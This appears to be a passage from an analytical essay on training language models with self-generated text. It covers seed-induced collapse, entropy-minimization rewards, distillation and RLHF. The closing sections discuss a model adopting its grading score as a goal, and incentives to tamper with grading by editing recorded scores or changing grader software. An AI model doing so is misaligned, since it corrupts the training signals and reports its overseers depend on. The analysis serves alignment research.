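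Liu and Han tested this on eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 Wikipedia openings, and Liu and Han then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the results. When every reply in every generation used the same seed, the share of unique four-word sequences from StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 98% to 15% over three generations. The share was 95% when the shared seed changed each generation, and more than 99% when each reply had its own seed. The model from the single-seed run had also learned the repeated phrases, since one phrase still appeared in 46% of its replies when Liu and Han sampled them with separate seeds.

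With separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their text under GPT-2 rose by at least a third and at most about doubled. The other three became incoherent within three generations. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up writing long runs of brackets and punctuation, which still counted as varied because every run was different. Liu and Han didn't test whether their training recipe caused this. Their program discouraged repeated words and dropped the least likely tokens, so even with separate seeds the samples didn't exactly follow the model's predicted probabilities, and we shouldn't expect the average change to be zero. Most of their results come from one chain per setting.

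The problem also appears in the data released with a published study of model collapse, where three-quarters of the texts in one generation occurred 54 to 60 times each. A shared seed would produce about that many copies in batches of 64. Some of the rapid collapse researchers have reported may therefore come from the sampling software, though Liu and Han don't know how much.

### Rewarding confidence

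A model that imitates its own samples only drifts towards certainty. Several papers from 2025 push models there deliberately. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, gave models science and math problems without the answers. The reward for a response of $T$ tokens was minus the average entropy of the model's forecasts while writing it:

$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(q_t)$$

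The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, solved before and after training with different rewards. The format reward depends only on whether the answer is in the required format. The random reward is a coin flip. Self-certainty, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), measures how far the model's forecast is from giving every token the same probability.

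| Test | Before | Format | Random | Self-certainty | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 |
| AMC (competition math) | 42.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| AIME (harder competition math) | 11.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 31.1 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 36.5 |
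| Average | 50.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 57.7 |

The low-entropy reward raised the average by 7.5 points, but the format reward and the coin flip each raised it by 2.6, so about a third of the gain may have little to do with confidence. The models trained on the problems used to test them, except on GSM8K, which has separate training problems. On GSM8K, the low-entropy reward beat the format reward by more than one point for only one of six models, Mistral 7B (49.2% against 39.3%). So there is stronger evidence that rewarding confidence improves performance on the problems a model trains on than that the improvement carries over to new problems.

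Other work reports larger gains. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used negative entropy as the only reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way matched or beat versions trained on 60,000 problems with known answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over what an answer means, so "4" and "four" count as the same answer. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on math tests rose from 33.7% to 51.6%.

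These methods can reward different things. Reinforcement learning with a low-entropy reward scores "Monday, Tuesday," above "The coin came up" because its continuation is more predictable, so the model learns to choose such openings more often. Agarwal and colleagues also tried reducing the entropy at each position of text the model had already written. That makes each forecast more certain but doesn't reward the model for having chosen an easy opening. Unlike pretraining, the reinforcement learning version therefore directly rewards steering towards predictable text.

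### When confidence tracks correctness

Training a model to be more confident in its own answers can improve its accuracy, even though it gets no new information about the answers, because its most likely answer can be right more often than a sampled one. Suppose that on 80 of 100 problems, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2. On the other 20, it gives the correct answer 0.3 and a common mistake 0.7. Sampling gets 38% of the problems right on average. If training moves all the probability to the answer that was already most likely, the model gets 80% right.

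With the proportions reversed, the same training lowers accuracy from 32% to 20%. So the training helps when the model's top answer is usually right and its errors are scattered among several alternatives, but hurts when many problems have one tempting wrong answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence tracked accuracy most closely in the last few tokens of a response, where the model states its answer. Confidence in the early tokens was only weakly related to accuracy.

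*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains after about ten training steps on a single problem, without its answer. Such brief training can hardly teach a model much mathematics, and the paper finds that it raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Agarwal and colleagues likewise conclude that lowering entropy brings out abilities the models already had, and one of their methods lowers entropy without changing the weights.

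In the two training runs that Prabhudesai and colleagues plotted, accuracy rose along with confidence. But the reward doesn't depend on accuracy. Training on it would keep raising the model's confidence in the answers it already favored, right or wrong, and a model that wrote one word forever with complete certainty would get the highest reward. Someone who wants to stop the training before it does harm therefore needs some known answers to check against, even if the training itself uses none.

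### Teachers, raters and answer keys

An outside judge can give self-written text a definite standard. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text, and a teacher model gives its own forecast $o$ at every position. A common version trains the student to minimize

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,o) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\ln q(w) - \ln o(w)\right]$$

If the student gives A a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.4, this divergence is 0.184 nats. It is zero only when the student also gives A 0.4. A student scored only on its own samples would have no unique best forecast. Without the $\ln q(w)$ term, the program would reward only $\ln o(w)$, and the student would do best by always writing B, which the teacher gives a higher probability than A.

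The student's accuracy then measures how well it predicts the teacher's output. If the student guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, a teacher that predicts ordinary text could treat the guess as an informed statement, which would train the student to go on discussing Maxwell with confidence. The teacher could correct the student only if its predictions reflected who wrote the paper, or at least that the name was a guess.

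In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original forecast $q_0$. If $r(y)$ is the score of reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$q(y) \;\propto\; q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model initially gives reply A a probability of 0.7 and reply B a probability of 0.3, A scores 0 and B scores 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The model should then write B with a probability of 0.76. This probability is a compromise between the old forecast and the score, so it doesn't estimate how often people write B or how likely B is to be true.

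When answers can be checked, a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. As in the earlier example, a model that is 70% sure of *Canberra* gets the highest expected reward by always writing it, although its expected log loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.7. This reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the model's token probabilities, even though the answer key is a real standard.

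The table compares four training signals for the same model, which starts with probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The teacher assigns A a probability of 0.4, the answer key lists only B as correct, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities.

| What the program trains on | Average push | Where the forecast ends up |
|---|---|---|
| fresh samples from the model | none | drifts to certainty of A or B |
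| the model's confidence | towards A | certainty of A |
| the teacher's forecast | towards B | 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B |
| the answer key | towards B | certainty of B |

Only the teacher's forecast still rewards the student for matching a set of probabilities. With a preference score or an answer key, the model's probabilities describe how it acts, and the score measures how good the action was. Training on self-written text can also combine prediction with an outside result. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, a model repeatedly retrains on its own games, labelled with their real results. Each round of retraining doubles its odds of choosing the better opening, and it approaches perfect play.

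### Changed behavior and changed goals

We can't determine a model's goals from any of these experiments. A low-entropy reward could produce a model that writes confidently out of habit, as imitating a confident author would. It could also produce a model that represents its own uncertainty and chooses text that will reduce it. Both models could write the same answers to every training problem and earn the same rewards. Collapse is even weaker evidence of a goal, because repeated sampling alone brings the 0.7/0.3 forecast to certainty.

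To tell a habit from a goal, an experimenter would need a situation where the two lead to different behavior. For example, the experimenter could train a model on math with a low-entropy reward, then let it choose between two unfamiliar tools, one of which returns much more predictable text. Habits from math problems should have little effect on this choice, while a general preference for predictable text would favor the more predictable tool. If the model consistently chose that tool, the experimenter would still need to check why, because the same training could have taught it to prefer simple or familiar options.

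Post-training could also change what counts as loss for a predictor that values low loss. Pretraining is equally consistent with the goal of low log loss on text and the goal of a good value for whatever number the training program optimizes. When developers switch to optimizing a grader's score, only the second goal changes to getting a good score. A model that still aimed for low log loss might earn high scores anyway, either because training had instilled the right habits or because it understood that the program would change it if its replies scored low. High scores therefore don't establish that the model has adopted the score as its goal.

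### The score a reply would have received

If a model does adopt the score as its goal, it could aim for the score a reply actually receives or the score it would receive if someone graded it. During training the two goals coincide, because a program grades the replies. Once people start using the model, most replies get no grade, so the second goal still applies but the first seems to no longer refer to anything, as happened with prediction loss.

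A model that maximizes its recorded score can behave differently in deployment from one that maximizes the score its reply would get if graded. Suppose a developer grades one reply in 1,000, and the model can produce a reply that would score 0.9 or one that would score 0.6. If it can't predict which replies the developer will grade, the better one raises its expected recorded score by 0.0003, which is enough to determine its choice. If it can predict that nobody will grade this reply, both options leave the recorded score unchanged, but a model that maximizes the hypothetical score still produces the reply that would score 0.9.

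The hypothetical score is often better defined than a hypothetical next token. A reward model is a fixed calculation, so any reply has a particular score even if nobody computes it. No comparable calculation gives the next word of an author who doesn't exist. The score is less definite when the grader is a person, because it depends on who reads the reply and how carefully. An answer key doesn't cover a request for a poem. Developers also replace their reward models, so the goal would have to specify a version.

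A definite score can still be a bad target. Suppose a grader gives 0.8 to any reply that confidently names an author and 0.5 to one that says the author is unknown. A model with four equally likely candidates scores best by naming one, although it will be wrong three times out of four. In a case like this, pretraining on text by writers who knew the answer would have favored a probability of 0.25 for each name. If a model aims for the score this grader would give, it will keep guessing even in conversations that nobody grades.

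The two goals also create different reasons to interfere with grading. Changing a recorded 0.6 to 0.9 in a database serves the goal of high recorded scores, but it doesn't change the score the grader would have given the reply. Changing today's grading software could raise all of a model's hypothetical scores at once if they are defined as the scores that software would give, but not if they are defined as the scores from the version used in training.
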